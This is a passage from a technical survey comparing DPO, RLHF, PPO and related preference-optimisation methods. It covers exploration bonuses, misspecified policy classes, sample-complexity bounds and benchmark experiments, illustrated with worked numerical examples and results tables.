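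Huang and colleagues show that without this condition, RPO can fail on their problem with two rare responses, just as DPO does. The two candidate rewards assign the same probabilities to every response in the dataset, so the supervised loss cannot distinguish them either. If the adversary could use the average of the two candidates, both rare responses would have an estimated reward of ½, no higher than the safe response's, and the policy would almost always give the safe response. χPO does not need this condition.

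Liu and colleagues applied RPO to the training recipes of two released chat models with about 7 billion parameters, Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma. The resulting models consistently scored higher than DPO-trained ones on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the probability of preferred responses fell much less. They note that earlier methods included similar supervised terms, so the theory provides an explanation for an existing practice as well as a reason to use it. But the theory does not guarantee that the practice works for neural networks.

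### Asking for the comparisons that are missing

When people can judge new responses, uncertainty becomes a reason to try a response. Zhu and colleagues point out that their estimation bound also indicates which pair to compare next, namely the one with the largest value of

‖φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)‖_(Σ + λI)⁻¹

In the four-response example, no pair has a more uncertain reward gap than A and C, because they differ in the first feature, which the data barely cover. About 100 comparisons of A and C would estimate their gap of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.22, enough to show that A is worse. Sampling pairs from the current model could take much longer to show this. After the unlucky comparison, the fitted reward is higher for A and B, so the model would mostly produce those two, and comparing them gives no information about the first feature.

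Xiong and colleagues analyse data collection for the KL-penalised objective that developers use. Earlier theory usually judged a policy by its reward alone, which makes the best policy deterministic. They argue that this misses part of the goal, since a policy that only maximised a safety reward would tend to refuse every request. They assume linear rewards and study fixed data, newly collected data and a mixture of the two, using pessimism when the data is fixed.

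When new data can be collected, training proceeds in rounds. A main policy learns from all the judgements so far, and a second policy, the enhancer, supplies the other response in each pair. In the theory, the enhancer produces responses whose reward relative to the main policy is uncertain. That uncertainty is difficult to measure for a large network, so the practical version uses variants of the main policy as enhancers, and the theorem does not exactly cover this version. The KL penalty is always measured against the original model, whereas some iterative forms of DPO reset the reference to the latest policy and so optimise the reward without a fixed penalty.

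In experiments that started from Zephyr-SFT-7B, the iterative methods outperformed offline DPO, and the resulting policy won 34.79% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. That figure reflects the whole training process, so it does not measure the effect of the choice of enhancer alone.

### Why a KL penalty can lower regret

Regret is the total amount by which the policies used in all rounds fall short of the best one. A KL penalty can make it grow much more slowly. As the first section showed, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π⋆), so a policy's loss is exactly β KL(π ‖ π⋆). If the policy is optimal for a slightly wrong reward, its loss is approximately

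(variance of the reward error) / (2β), over responses from π⋆

The loss therefore depends on the square of the error. In the first section's example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, overrating response C by 0.1 produces a loss of about 0.0012, and by 0.05, about 0.0003. When the comparisons cover the relevant responses, the error shrinks like 1/√n and the loss like 1/n. With one new comparison per round, regret over T rounds grows like 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, which is roughly log T. A loss that shrinks like 1/√n, as in the bounds for the unpenalised reward, leads to regret that grows like √T. After 10,000 rounds, log T is about 9 and √T is 100.

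The approximation holds only when reward errors are well below β. At β = 0.1, reducing them to that level may take a great many comparisons, and the factor 1/β magnifies the effect of each remaining error. The faster rate also assumes coverage, so exploration is still necessary.

### XPO and the exploration bonus

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, build exploration into the DPO loss. Their method, XPO, reverses the sign of the supervised term:

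XPO loss = DPO loss + α E[log π(y′|x)]

where y′ comes from the reference policy and α sets the strength of the bonus. Training now lowers the probability of responses that the reference already produces, which pushes the policy towards others. The comparisons limit how far this can go, because the policy must still explain the judgements collected so far.

The algebra behind RPO shows why this amounts to optimism. In RPO, the adversary picks a plausible reward that makes the achievable advantage over the baseline small, whereas XPO picks one that makes it large. Suppose three rewards fit the data equally well. Under one, both rare responses are worthless, and under each of the other two, one rare response is excellent. Plain DPO does not favour any of the three rewards and may keep giving the safe response. XPO favours a reward under which a rare response is excellent, so the policy produces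 that response and people judge it. If they judge it bad, the new data rule that reward out. Sampling from the reference would produce a particular rare response only about once in 2n attempts.

On a fixed dataset the same bonus would be harmful, since no new judgement could correct a bad guess. With new data, XPO avoids the convexity condition that limits RPO, because it maximises over both the policy and the reward, and the order of two maximisations makes no difference. Xie and colleagues call XPO the first practical exploration method for RLHF with a sample-efficiency guarantee for general function classes. Its computations are close to DPO's, apart from generating and labelling new responses. The case for XPO is mainly theoretical, and they leave bounds that adapt to the difficulty of a particular problem to future work.

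### Choosing which responses to pair

A developer can also keep the same loss and change only how the model generates pairs. *PILAF* (2025) does this with a practical sampling rule derived from a theoretical one. The experiments used DPO in two settings, collecting new preferences after each epoch in one and after every training step in the other. In both, the method reached a higher reward than every other sampler tested while staying closer to the reference model. In the epoch-by-epoch setting, it cut annotation and computing costs by more than 40%.

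Those savings come from experiments with simulated annotators, in which one reward model, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, supplied all the preference labels and also measured the final reward. The experiments therefore show that better pairs help a policy learn one fixed, consistent reward, but the savings may be smaller with people who disagree or make mistakes.

Developers can also get more information from the judgements they already pay for. Zhu and colleagues prove that splitting rankings into pairs, as OpenAI's InstructGPT team did, still recovers the right reward. They also prove that fitting each ranking as a whole gives more precise estimates in large samples. In their simulations, which used random three-dimensional features rather than a language model, the benefit was larger for rankings of nine responses than for rankings of four.

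## What does DPO learn when the model cannot represent the best policy?

DPO can fail even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, comparisons are unlimited and the reference policy covers every response. Its derivation assumes an unrestricted policy class, which always contains the RLHF optimum π⋆. The policies a real network can represent may not include π⋆, and developers often restrict them further by training only some layers or a small set of added weights. If π⋆ is outside the class, the DPO loss still has a minimum, but the derivation no longer applies to the policy that minimizes it.

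### A projection that depends on the comparison counts

Each policy has an implicit reward, so a policy class defines the set of rewards that DPO can express. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DPO picks the reward in this set that minimises

sum over pairs of n(y, y′) × KL(true preference probability ‖ fitted probability)

where n(y, y′) is the number of comparisons between y and y′. Pukdee and colleagues found the same kind of projection for preferences that no score can represent. Here a perfect score exists, but the policy class cannot express it, so the counts again decide which pairs DPO fits well.

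In Gopalan and colleagues' example, three responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and lowering it does the reverse. No value of θ fits more than one of the three reward gaps.

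| Pair | True reward gap | Implicit reward gap | Value of βθ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −1 | 2βθ | −0.5 |
| A minus C | 1 | βθ | 1 |
| B minus C | 2 | −βθ | −2 |

If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, DPO makes βθ close to 1. People prefer A to C, and this policy can fit that preference only by raising θ, which makes B, the best response, less likely. The average reward is 2 plus the probability of B minus the probability of C. Whenever θ is positive, B is less likely than C, so the policy is worse than the reference.

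The table gives results for β = 1. The DPO and AuxDPO rows match the numerical runs by Gopalan and colleagues, and maximising the RLHF objective over θ gives the last row.

| Policy | θ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, 50 of 60 comparisons between A and C | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 1.90 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 |
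| AuxDPO, either set of counts | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 2.20 |
| Exact RLHF optimum within the class | −1.0 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 2.42 |

In the second row, the best response has become the least likely. A smaller β makes this worse, because the counts determine the product βθ, so θ grows as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, the policy trained with DPO gives response A 98% of the time and B 0.03%. IPO and DPOP, a DPO variant that penalises falls in the preferred response's probability, also moved θ the wrong way, though only to 0.10.

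This failure is different from likelihood displacement. The DPO loss has a single minimum in this example, so neither a better optimiser nor more data in the same proportions would help.

Two-stage RLHF avoids the problem if its reward model learns the three rewards accurately. The second stage searches for the best θ under those rewards. Since θ = 0 gives the reference policy and has no KL penalty, the exact maximiser's average reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. A PPO run may not find that maximiser, so it doesn't have the same guarantee.

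The example depends on some pairs being compared much more often than others. When the A–B and B–C pairs are equally common, DPO moves the wrong way only if A–C comparisons are more than about 3.65 times as common as either. In the original DPO recipe, the responses come from the reference policy, which is uniform here, so all pairs would be equally common and DPO would improve the policy. The risk is greater for developers who reuse a dataset whose pairs came from another source. But sampling from the reference policy does not always prevent the problem, as a second example below shows.

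### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues derive a remedy from how RLHF behaves when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference. To a first approximation, a small change in θ alters the average reward only through the gap between the rewards of A and B, because θ raises one and lowers the other by equal amounts. The reward of C therefore does not affect which way RLHF moves θ. DPO goes wrong because it also fits θ to the comparisons with C.

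AuxDPO gives each response in the data an additional trainable offset δ, which takes part in the loss but not in the policy:

AuxDPO loss = −E[log σ(implicit reward gap + δ_w − δ_l)] + λ ‖average of δ(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y|x)‖²

The gradient ∇ is with respect to the model's parameters. The penalty restricts the offsets to the part of the reward that cannot affect RLHF's first step. In the example, A and B must therefore have the same offset, while C can have any offset. Offsets of 2.5 for A and B and 1 for C, with βθ = −0.5, reproduce the rewards 2, 3 and 1 exactly. All three pairs now fit, so the counts no longer matter.

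Gopalan and colleagues prove that the population version of AuxDPO comes arbitrarily close to the RLHF solution when β is large enough. At β = 1 the approximation is rough, since AuxDPO stops at θ = −0.5 and the exact optimum is near −1.0.

For large models, the practical version of AuxDPO also differs from the one the theorem covers. An 8-billion-parameter model has many more parameters than a preference dataset has responses, so the gradients of different responses will usually be linearly independent. Enforcing the constraint exactly would then force every offset to zero and reduce AuxDPO to DPO. The practical version instead uses a soft penalty within each batch, adds a small reward for larger offsets and caps their size. The offsets may therefore help as much by absorbing noisy labels as by correcting the projection.

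The experiments compared AuxDPO with DPO using three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks: RewardBench v2, which contains preferred and rejected responses, and MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions in many subjects. In one setup, the models were trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest. In the other, they were trained on UltraFeedback. AuxDPO ranked preferred answers above rejected ones more often than DPO did in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data.

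The share of MMLU-Pro questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly is a more direct test, because it measures what the model generates.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

Gopalan and colleagues also varied how much of the model they trained. AuxDPO had a clear advantage when they trained only the last block or a small adapter, which fits the theory, since those policy classes are the most restricted. But AuxDPO also gained a lot when they trained every parameter, where misspecification should matter least. The experiments did not include RLHF, so they show that AuxDPO improves on DPO, but not that it does so by approaching the RLHF solution.

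### Which method suffers from which limitation

RLHF can also be misspecified, because its reward model may be unable to represent the true reward. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare RLHF with DPO, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation, and judge each policy by the KL-regularised objective under the true reward.

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy class contains π⋆ | Better method |
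|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither: both find π⋆ |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or a tie |
| No | Yes | DPO, or a tie |
| No | No | A tie if both classes express the same rewards; otherwise either |

For the second row, Shi and colleagues use the same one-parameter policy and uniform start, but with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. Comparisons of A with B split evenly, comparisons of A with C favour raising θ, and comparisons of B with C favour lowering it by the same amount. When all pairs are equally common, DPO stays at θ = 0 for any β and answers C a third of the time. RLHF can do better by strongly favouring either A or B once the reward is more than three times β. At β = 0.1, the best such policy scores 0.89 on the objective, compared with 0.67 for DPO. So DPO can also fail when the pairs come from the reference policy, although here it only fails to improve on that policy.

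Collecting new comparisons does not necessarily help. In a numerical version of this example with a limit on θ, online DPO reached the same poor solution as offline DPO, even with PILAF's rule for choosing pairs.

In the third row, the policy is unrestricted, but the reward model must score C halfway between A and B. The best fit gives all three the same score, so RLHF leaves the policy unchanged. DPO finds π⋆, which splits its answers almost evenly between A and B and scores 0.96. This could happen when the reward model is much smaller than the policy, as in InstructGPT, which used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion.

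When the reward and policy classes are both too small but express the same rewards, reward modeling and DPO solve the same fitting problem and learn the same reward. The DPO policy is already optimal for that reward, so the second stage of RLHF does not improve on it. Online DPO can outperform both in this case because sampling from the current policy changes how much each error counts in the fit.

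If the reward and policy classes differ, whether RLHF or DPO does better can depend on luck. In one construction, the reward model can express only one reward, which wrongly favours A over B. RLHF then beats DPO, 0.73 to 0.67, because this error happens to break the tie between A and B. In another, RLHF has the more expressive reward model but loses by about five millionths of a point because the fitted reward exaggerates the true gaps. These results prove that neither method is always better, but they don't indicate how large the differences are in practice.

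Shi and colleagues tested the cases with GPT-2-large on a public safety dataset, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. DPO also did better when both were weak, which they attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two. The experiments used online DPO, and the RLHF runs fitted reward gaps by regression instead of using PPO.

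### Why a policy has more to represent

Which row of the table describes real language models? Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size. A reward model reads a finished response and scores it. A policy has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists, so π⋆ must take account of where each token is likely to lead. It multiplies the reference probability of a token by exp(q/β), up to a normalising factor, where

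q(token) = β log E[exp(r(finished response)/β)]

and the average is over the ways the reference policy might continue after that token.

Suppose a correct final answer has reward 1 and a wrong one has reward 0. When the reference policy opens by setting out the steps, it reaches the correct answer 90% of the time, and when it opens with a guess, 10% of the time. A reward model needs only to recognise the correct answer. With β = 1, the optimal policy must also multiply the odds of the careful opening against the guess by

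(0.9e + 0.1) / (0.1e + 0.9) ≈ 2.2

though the reward does not mention openings at all. If the reference policy were equally successful after both, the factor would be 1. The policy's target therefore mixes the reward with the habits of the reference model, even when the reward itself is simple.

This argument gives a reason to expect misspecification but doesn't prove it. Recognising a correct answer can be hard too, and the policy starts from the reference model, whose weights already contain information about how its responses tend to continue. The next section covers experiments on this gap between generating and verifying answers. The argument also applies to the policy that RLHF trains. RLHF has the advantage in the second row of the table because it looks for the best policy in the class, while DPO looks for the policy that best fits the comparisons.

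### The sparse-reward separation

Shi and colleagues also show how the harder target could make DPO need more data, even when both classes are large enough. They find no difference in the simplest linear setting, where reward and policy use the same features of a whole response, so they construct a task with two-token responses and d features per token. The first token's reward depends on only k of its features. The second token's reward is a single feature, but its value depends on all d features of the first token. The optimal choice of first token takes the second token's reward into account, so DPO must learn d numbers, while only k matter in the reward model.

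The reward model uses an ℓ1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss and so favours solutions with few nonzero weights. After n comparisons, ignoring constants and the confidence level, the theorem states

reward model's error ≤ √(k log d / n)

DPO's error ≥ d / n

One bound has a square root and the other does not, which might suggest that they measure different things. Both in fact bound the mean squared error in reward gaps over the compared pairs, so they are comparable. But the first is an upper bound and the second a lower bound, and they prove an advantage only where the lower bound is the larger:

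d/n > √(k log d / n), which means n < d² / (k log d)

For a model with 4,096 features, ten of which matter, the limit is about 200,000 comparisons.

| Comparisons | DPO's error is at least | Reward model's error is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 200,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

In the last row, the theorem does not rule out that DPO is more accurate. An ordinary fit without the penalty also has an error of order d/n, so for large n the reward model's best guarantee here matches DPO's lower bound. Under stronger conditions, sparse estimators can reach k log d / n, which would preserve the reward model's advantage at every n, but this theorem does not establish that rate.

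The range also has a lower end, because DPO's bound holds only when n exceeds a multiple of the trace of Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the matrix of feature differences from the earlier estimation bound. Shi and colleagues assume that this trace is of order d, but it is at least d²/(4L²) if no feature vector is longer than L. Their assumption therefore requires L² to grow in proportion to d, while the constants in the bounds treat L as fixed. If L were fixed, DPO's bound would hold only from around d² comparisons, roughly where the advantage has already ended.

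Another theorem compares the quality of the trained policies. RLHF's loss is at most the fourth root of k log d / n, and DPO's is at least d/n, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. If those factors are about 1, the bounds show an advantage for RLHF only while n is below d^(4/3) / (k log d)^(1/3), or about 15,000 comparisons in the example.

Whether the difficulty is statistical is also debatable. The dense part of DPO's target, which involves all d features, comes from the reference policy and from features the model already has. A DPO learner could calculate this part in advance and penalise departures from it instead of from zero. The part left to learn would again be sparse, and a lemma that Shi and colleagues prove for the reward model would give DPO the same rate. The lower bound excludes this option by treating the dense part as unknown. For a real language model, the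 calculation would involve averaging over all possible continuations, so the advantage of a reward model may be that it avoids an intractable computation.

In the accompanying experiment, GPT-2-large was trained on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, either as a reward model or with DPO. The reward model predicted preferences better, especially with fewer comparisons. This agrees with the theorem's prediction, but the experiment doesn't test whether sparsity is the cause.

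### Reward dimension and policy dimension

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had earlier compared the methods by counting parameters. They assume a reward that is linear in d_R features and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and both methods reach their exact optimum. The loss is the shortfall in average reward, with no KL penalty. Ignoring constants, logarithms and factors for coverage, the bounds are

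RLHF: β KL(best policy ‖ π_ref) + √(d_R / n)

DPO: β KL(best policy ‖ π_ref) + d_P / (βn)

Both methods incur the first term because they optimise a penalised objective but are compared without the penalty. Shi and colleagues measure the penalised objective instead, partly to remove this term.

If DPO uses β = √(d_P/n), its second term becomes √(d_P/n), and the method with fewer parameters to learn has the better bound. With 100 reward features, 1,000 policy features and 100,000 comparisons, the second terms are 0.03 for RLHF and 0.10 for DPO. But at a fixed β, DPO's term shrinks like 1/n and RLHF's only like 1/√n. With β = 0.1 in this example, the two terms are equal at a million comparisons, and beyond that DPO's is smaller even though it has more features. At those sample sizes, the first term, which both bounds share, may well be larger than either.

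Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that is not linear. RLHF's loss then includes a constant error that more data cannot remove. DPO's loss includes an error equal to β times the KL divergence from the best policy in its class to π⋆, and they conclude that a suitable choice of β can control this error.

The example with rewards 1, 1 and 0 shows that lowering β may not be enough. As β shrinks, DPO's policy stays uniform while π⋆ gives C less and less probability, so the divergence between them grows almost in proportion to 1/β. The product of β and the divergence approaches 1/3, the average reward that DPO loses by answering C a third of the time. As in the table of four cases, an unsuitable reward class hurts RLHF and an unsuitable policy class hurts DPO.

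### Is the equivalence conditional on the reference policy?

Yang and colleagues draw the line between the methods elsewhere. Their theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the condition mentioned in the first section holds, namely that the RLHF optimum makes every preferred response more likely than the rejected one. This requires that the reference policy not favour the rejected response too strongly:

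log(π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) / β

Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO holds without this condition. In the main text, they accept that RLHF would also favour the rejected response when the condition fails. They argue that the two methods still differ because the DPO loss on a comparison always falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. They therefore place DPO's optimum at an infinite log-ratio, while RLHF's is finite.

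That is true when judgements of a pair are unanimous, and it is the overfitting Azar and colleagues described. But it is unrelated to the condition. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, and β = 1.

| Reference probability of A | Does the condition hold? | RLHF optimum | DPO, judgements in true proportion | DPO, one judgement for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
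| 50% | Yes | 73% | 73% | 100% |
| 2% | No | 5% | 5% | 100% |

In both rows, the methods agree when the data contain the judgements in their true proportions, and disagree when the data contain a single judgement and RLHF has the true reward. The theorem therefore fails in both directions. The 5% in the second row comes from the objective that the methods share, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a bad reference. A lower β would help either method, and at β = 0.1 both would answer A more than 99% of the time.

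Gölz and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF still share an optimum when annotators disagree, as long as policies are unrestricted and both methods use the same β.

Yang and colleagues report that the condition fails for 45.5% of the pairs in a preference dataset when the reference is Llama-3-8B-Instruct and β = 0.1. The reward gaps used to calculate this figure average only 0.02, which under the Bradley–Terry model would mean people choose the better response 50.5% of the time. The rewards are therefore probably not on the scale the condition assumes.

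A good policy can also violate the condition. The log-probability gaps between the paired responses have a standard deviation of 47, and differences in length can easily produce gaps of that size, since each additional token lowers a response's probability. A policy could give good answers 99% of the time but spread them over a million phrasings, each less likely than a single bad answer that it gives 1% of the time. It would then fail the condition on every pair containing that bad answer.

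Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for making preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. It leads to the DPO loss with a margin, so that training pushes each pair further apart:

margin = γ (1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x))

where γ sets the strength of the bonus. Taken literally, the margin is astronomically large for whole responses, whose probabilities are tiny, so a practical version has to rescale it. CPO also optimises a different objective from RLHF by design, and so does not restore an equivalence that DPO had lost.

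CPO outperformed DPO in tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, its win rate was 32.6%, compared with 28.9% for DPO. The difference was larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. When they used 20% of the dataset for this, CPO scored 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and DPO scored 17.2%.

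A margin that counteracts a bad reference policy can evidently help. But these experiments did not include RLHF, which has the same penalty for deviating from the reference policy, so they cannot show that the damage was specific to DPO.

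## Does reinforcement learning beat DPO, and why?

Most of the theorems so far compare DPO with the exact maximiser of the RLHF objective, so they leave out PPO's clipping, its critic and the many settings developers must tune. Xu and colleagues' proof that ideal PPO policies are a subset of DPO's also relies on the exact maximiser, but they measured how much the settings matter too. They trained CodeLlama-34B on APPS, a set of programming problems, and allowed it five attempts at each. Each PPO row below adds one change to the row above.

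| Training | Introductory problems solved | Competition problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| PPO with small batches | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| Normalised advantages | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| Large batches | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| Slowly moving reference policy | 44.4% | 9.1% |

With small batches, PPO more than halved the success rate on introductory problems. The last change improved the results, but the theorems no longer apply to PPO with this change because the KL penalty doesn't use a fixed reference policy. Experiments therefore have to determine which method works better in practice.

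### PPO against DPO in dialogue, safety and code

Xu and colleagues first compared the methods on dialogue, training Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answers won 42% of comparisons with DPO's, lost 30%, and tied the rest. PPO's lead was smaller, 36% to 28%, over an iterative form of DPO that samples new responses and labels them with a reward model.

On a safety dataset, the model trained with PPO gave safe answers 99.5% of the time, and the one trained with DPO only 55.4%. Most of that gap came from the data. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised DPO's safety rate to 71.8%. Dropping pairs of two unsafe responses raised it to 80.8%, and dropping pairs of two safe responses raised it to 95.8%. But the pairs of two safe responses were the only ones labelled by helpfulness, and without them DPO's helpfulness score fell from 2.46 to −2.86. Iterative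 DPO reached 99.9% safety, but its helpfulness score was similarly low, at −2.96. PPO's helpfulness score was 1.69, or 4.47 after the same fine-tuning on safe answers.

The most lopsided result is on CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems. The model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem, and up to ten that passed the public tests were then run on hidden tests.

| Model | Problems solved |
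|---|---|
| AlphaCode-41B, an earlier system from DeepMind | 16.4% |
| CodeLlama-34B, supervised fine-tuning only | 15.2% |
| CodeLlama-34B, DPO | 0.0% |
| CodeLlama-34B, iterative DPO | 3.2% |
| CodeLlama-34B, PPO | 22.4% |

AlphaCode started from a different base model, so the fine-tuned CodeLlama is the better baseline for judging PPO. PPO had no learned reward model in this experiment. It received a reward of 10 when a program passed every test case and 0 otherwise, so the tests gave it new, reliable information about each program it wrote. DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset, and after one epoch it wrote meaningless fragments. The experiment is strong evidence for reinforcement learning with automatic checks, but weaker evidence for RLHF, where the human judgements stay fixed. Better information can't explain all of PPO's advantage, though, because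 iterative DPO also used the test results to label programs.

PPO's advantage also depended on model size. On introductory APPS problems, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 30.0% before PPO and 29.4% after it. PPO helped only the models with 13 and 34 billion parameters.

### Separating the algorithm from the data

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts one at a time. They started from Tülu 2 13B and evaluated the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. To compare algorithms, they trained models with DPO and with PPO on the same comparisons from each of five datasets, using at most 60,908 from each.

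| Skill | PPO's average score minus DPO's |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| Overall | +0.7 |

The overall difference is statistically significant but small. PPO's safety advantage comes entirely from Chatbot Arena data, on which PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, DPO was very slightly safer on average. DPO was more truthful on four of the five datasets, by up to 8 points. PPO's models were much more likely to write out their reasoning on maths problems, which may explain some of their advantage there.

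The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's overall score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. A better reward model helped surprisingly little. Moving from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the reward model's RewardBench score from 61.0 to 73.6, but the PPO policy's overall score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly from gains in maths.

Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3 8B. They write that DPO did better, but in their results DPO scored 64.1, while PPO scored 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with a larger one. DPO did beat one PPO run, which added maths and coding prompts to the training mix and scored 58.9. DPO also beat PPO in the film-review experiment of Rafailov and colleagues described in the first section. PPO therefore did better in several careful comparisons, but not in every experiment.

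### Online and offline training with the same loss

PPO and DPO differ both in their loss and in where their responses come from. To isolate the second difference, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss for both online and offline training. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled four public datasets in place of human judges. The offline policy trained directly on these labels. The online policy trained on its own samples, judged by a 770-million-parameter preference model that was trained on the same labels. Both policies also had 770 million parameters.

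The online policies reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The online results used one fixed group of settings, while the offline results pooled many. However, the online method's preference model took both responses as input together, so it could represent preferences that no single reward function can.

Next, Tang and colleagues tested whether online training wins because it sees a wider range of responses. They saved every comparison from an online run and used them as an offline dataset. Training on this dataset in its original order reproduces the online run exactly. Training on the same data in random order did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena data. Slight shuffling did no harm, so the samples need to come from roughly the current policy rather than exactly from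 it.

Training on better responses did not close the gap either. When both responses in each pair came from a strong, fully trained online policy, offline training barely improved on the starting model. Pairs that included a response from the starting model worked better.

The offline policies' implicit rewards ordered 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, compared with less than 50% for the online policies, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, which many of the guarantees in earlier sections concern, is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a policy's responses.

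The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as the policy grew to 11 billion parameters. It also appeared with a simpler loss that trains the policy to imitate the winner of each pair, again except on Chatbot Arena data. But with that loss, training on the shuffled data worked as well as online training, so whether order matters seems to depend on the loss.

### How much the offline loss matters

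A comparison with DPO can also make offline training look worse than it is. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, give one analysis that covers DPO, IPO and many related losses. Their benchmark is a policy that minimises the expected loss on every possible pair at once. For DPO with Bradley–Terry preferences, it is the RLHF optimum. They assume that the policy class contains this benchmark, that log-probabilities are bounded and that the data cover the benchmark's responses to within a factor C. If training gets within ε of the lowest possible loss, then for small ε

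average KL(benchmark ‖ learned policy) is at most of order √(Cε/c)

where c is the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it rises on either side of its minimum. The squared loss in IPO has the same curvature everywhere. The logistic loss in DPO flattens as the implicit reward gap grows: its curvature is 0.25 at a gap of zero and about 0.0007 at a gap of 7.3. A flat loss is a problem because very different policies can then have almost the same loss.

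This guarantee requires coverage of only one policy, whereas Song and colleagues need global coverage for DPO, because the two results measure different things. The forward KL divergence above averages over the benchmark's responses, so bad responses that the learned policy adds barely affect it. In the three-response counterexample from the section on coverage, the policy that puts 9.5% of its probability on the unseen response has a forward divergence of only 0.1, even though its reverse divergence from the reference is infinite.

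Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and IPO separately. DPO peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while IPO improved at a similar rate and stayed stable. By the end, the average gap in log-ratios was 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. If an experiment trains DPO for too long, reinforcement learning could therefore appear to have an advantage that a different offline loss would also provide. But the loss can't be the full explanation, because Tang and colleagues used IPO and still found that online training did better.

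### Why a reward model should add nothing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under idealised conditions the two-stage method gains nothing over offline training. Suppose the reward models can express exactly the rewards log π(y|x) for policies π in the policy class. Set β to 1, and replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. If the reward that best fits the comparisons is log π̂, the second stage maximises

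E[log π̂(y|x)] + entropy of π = −KL(π ‖ π̂)

where the average is over responses from π. The maximum is at π̂, so exact reinforcement learning returns the policy that was already inside the reward model. Offline training on the same comparisons finds π̂ directly.

A second theorem includes the reference policy. It assumes that the policy class contains the policies that would fit the data best if any distribution were allowed, both with and without the reference policy in the loss. Neither theorem needs coverage or unlimited data, because both methods fit the same dataset. The result agrees with the four-case analysis of Shi and colleagues, in which the methods perform equally well if the policy and reward classes can express the same rewards.

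The theorems show that RLHF and DPO have the same set of best solutions, but a finite dataset often has many, as in the earlier example with two unconnected pairs of responses. The theorems don't guarantee that training with each method will reach the same one.

Swamy and colleagues add a more general objection based on the data-processing inequality from information theory, which states that processing data can't add information about its source. The reward model learns from the comparisons and then labels the policy's new samples, so those labels contain no information about people's preferences that was missing from the comparisons and the starting model. Given the reward model, one could in principle compute the optimal policy without sampling. But the inequality only limits the information available. It doesn't guarantee that DPO uses that information as fully as a reward model does.

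### A gap under controlled conditions

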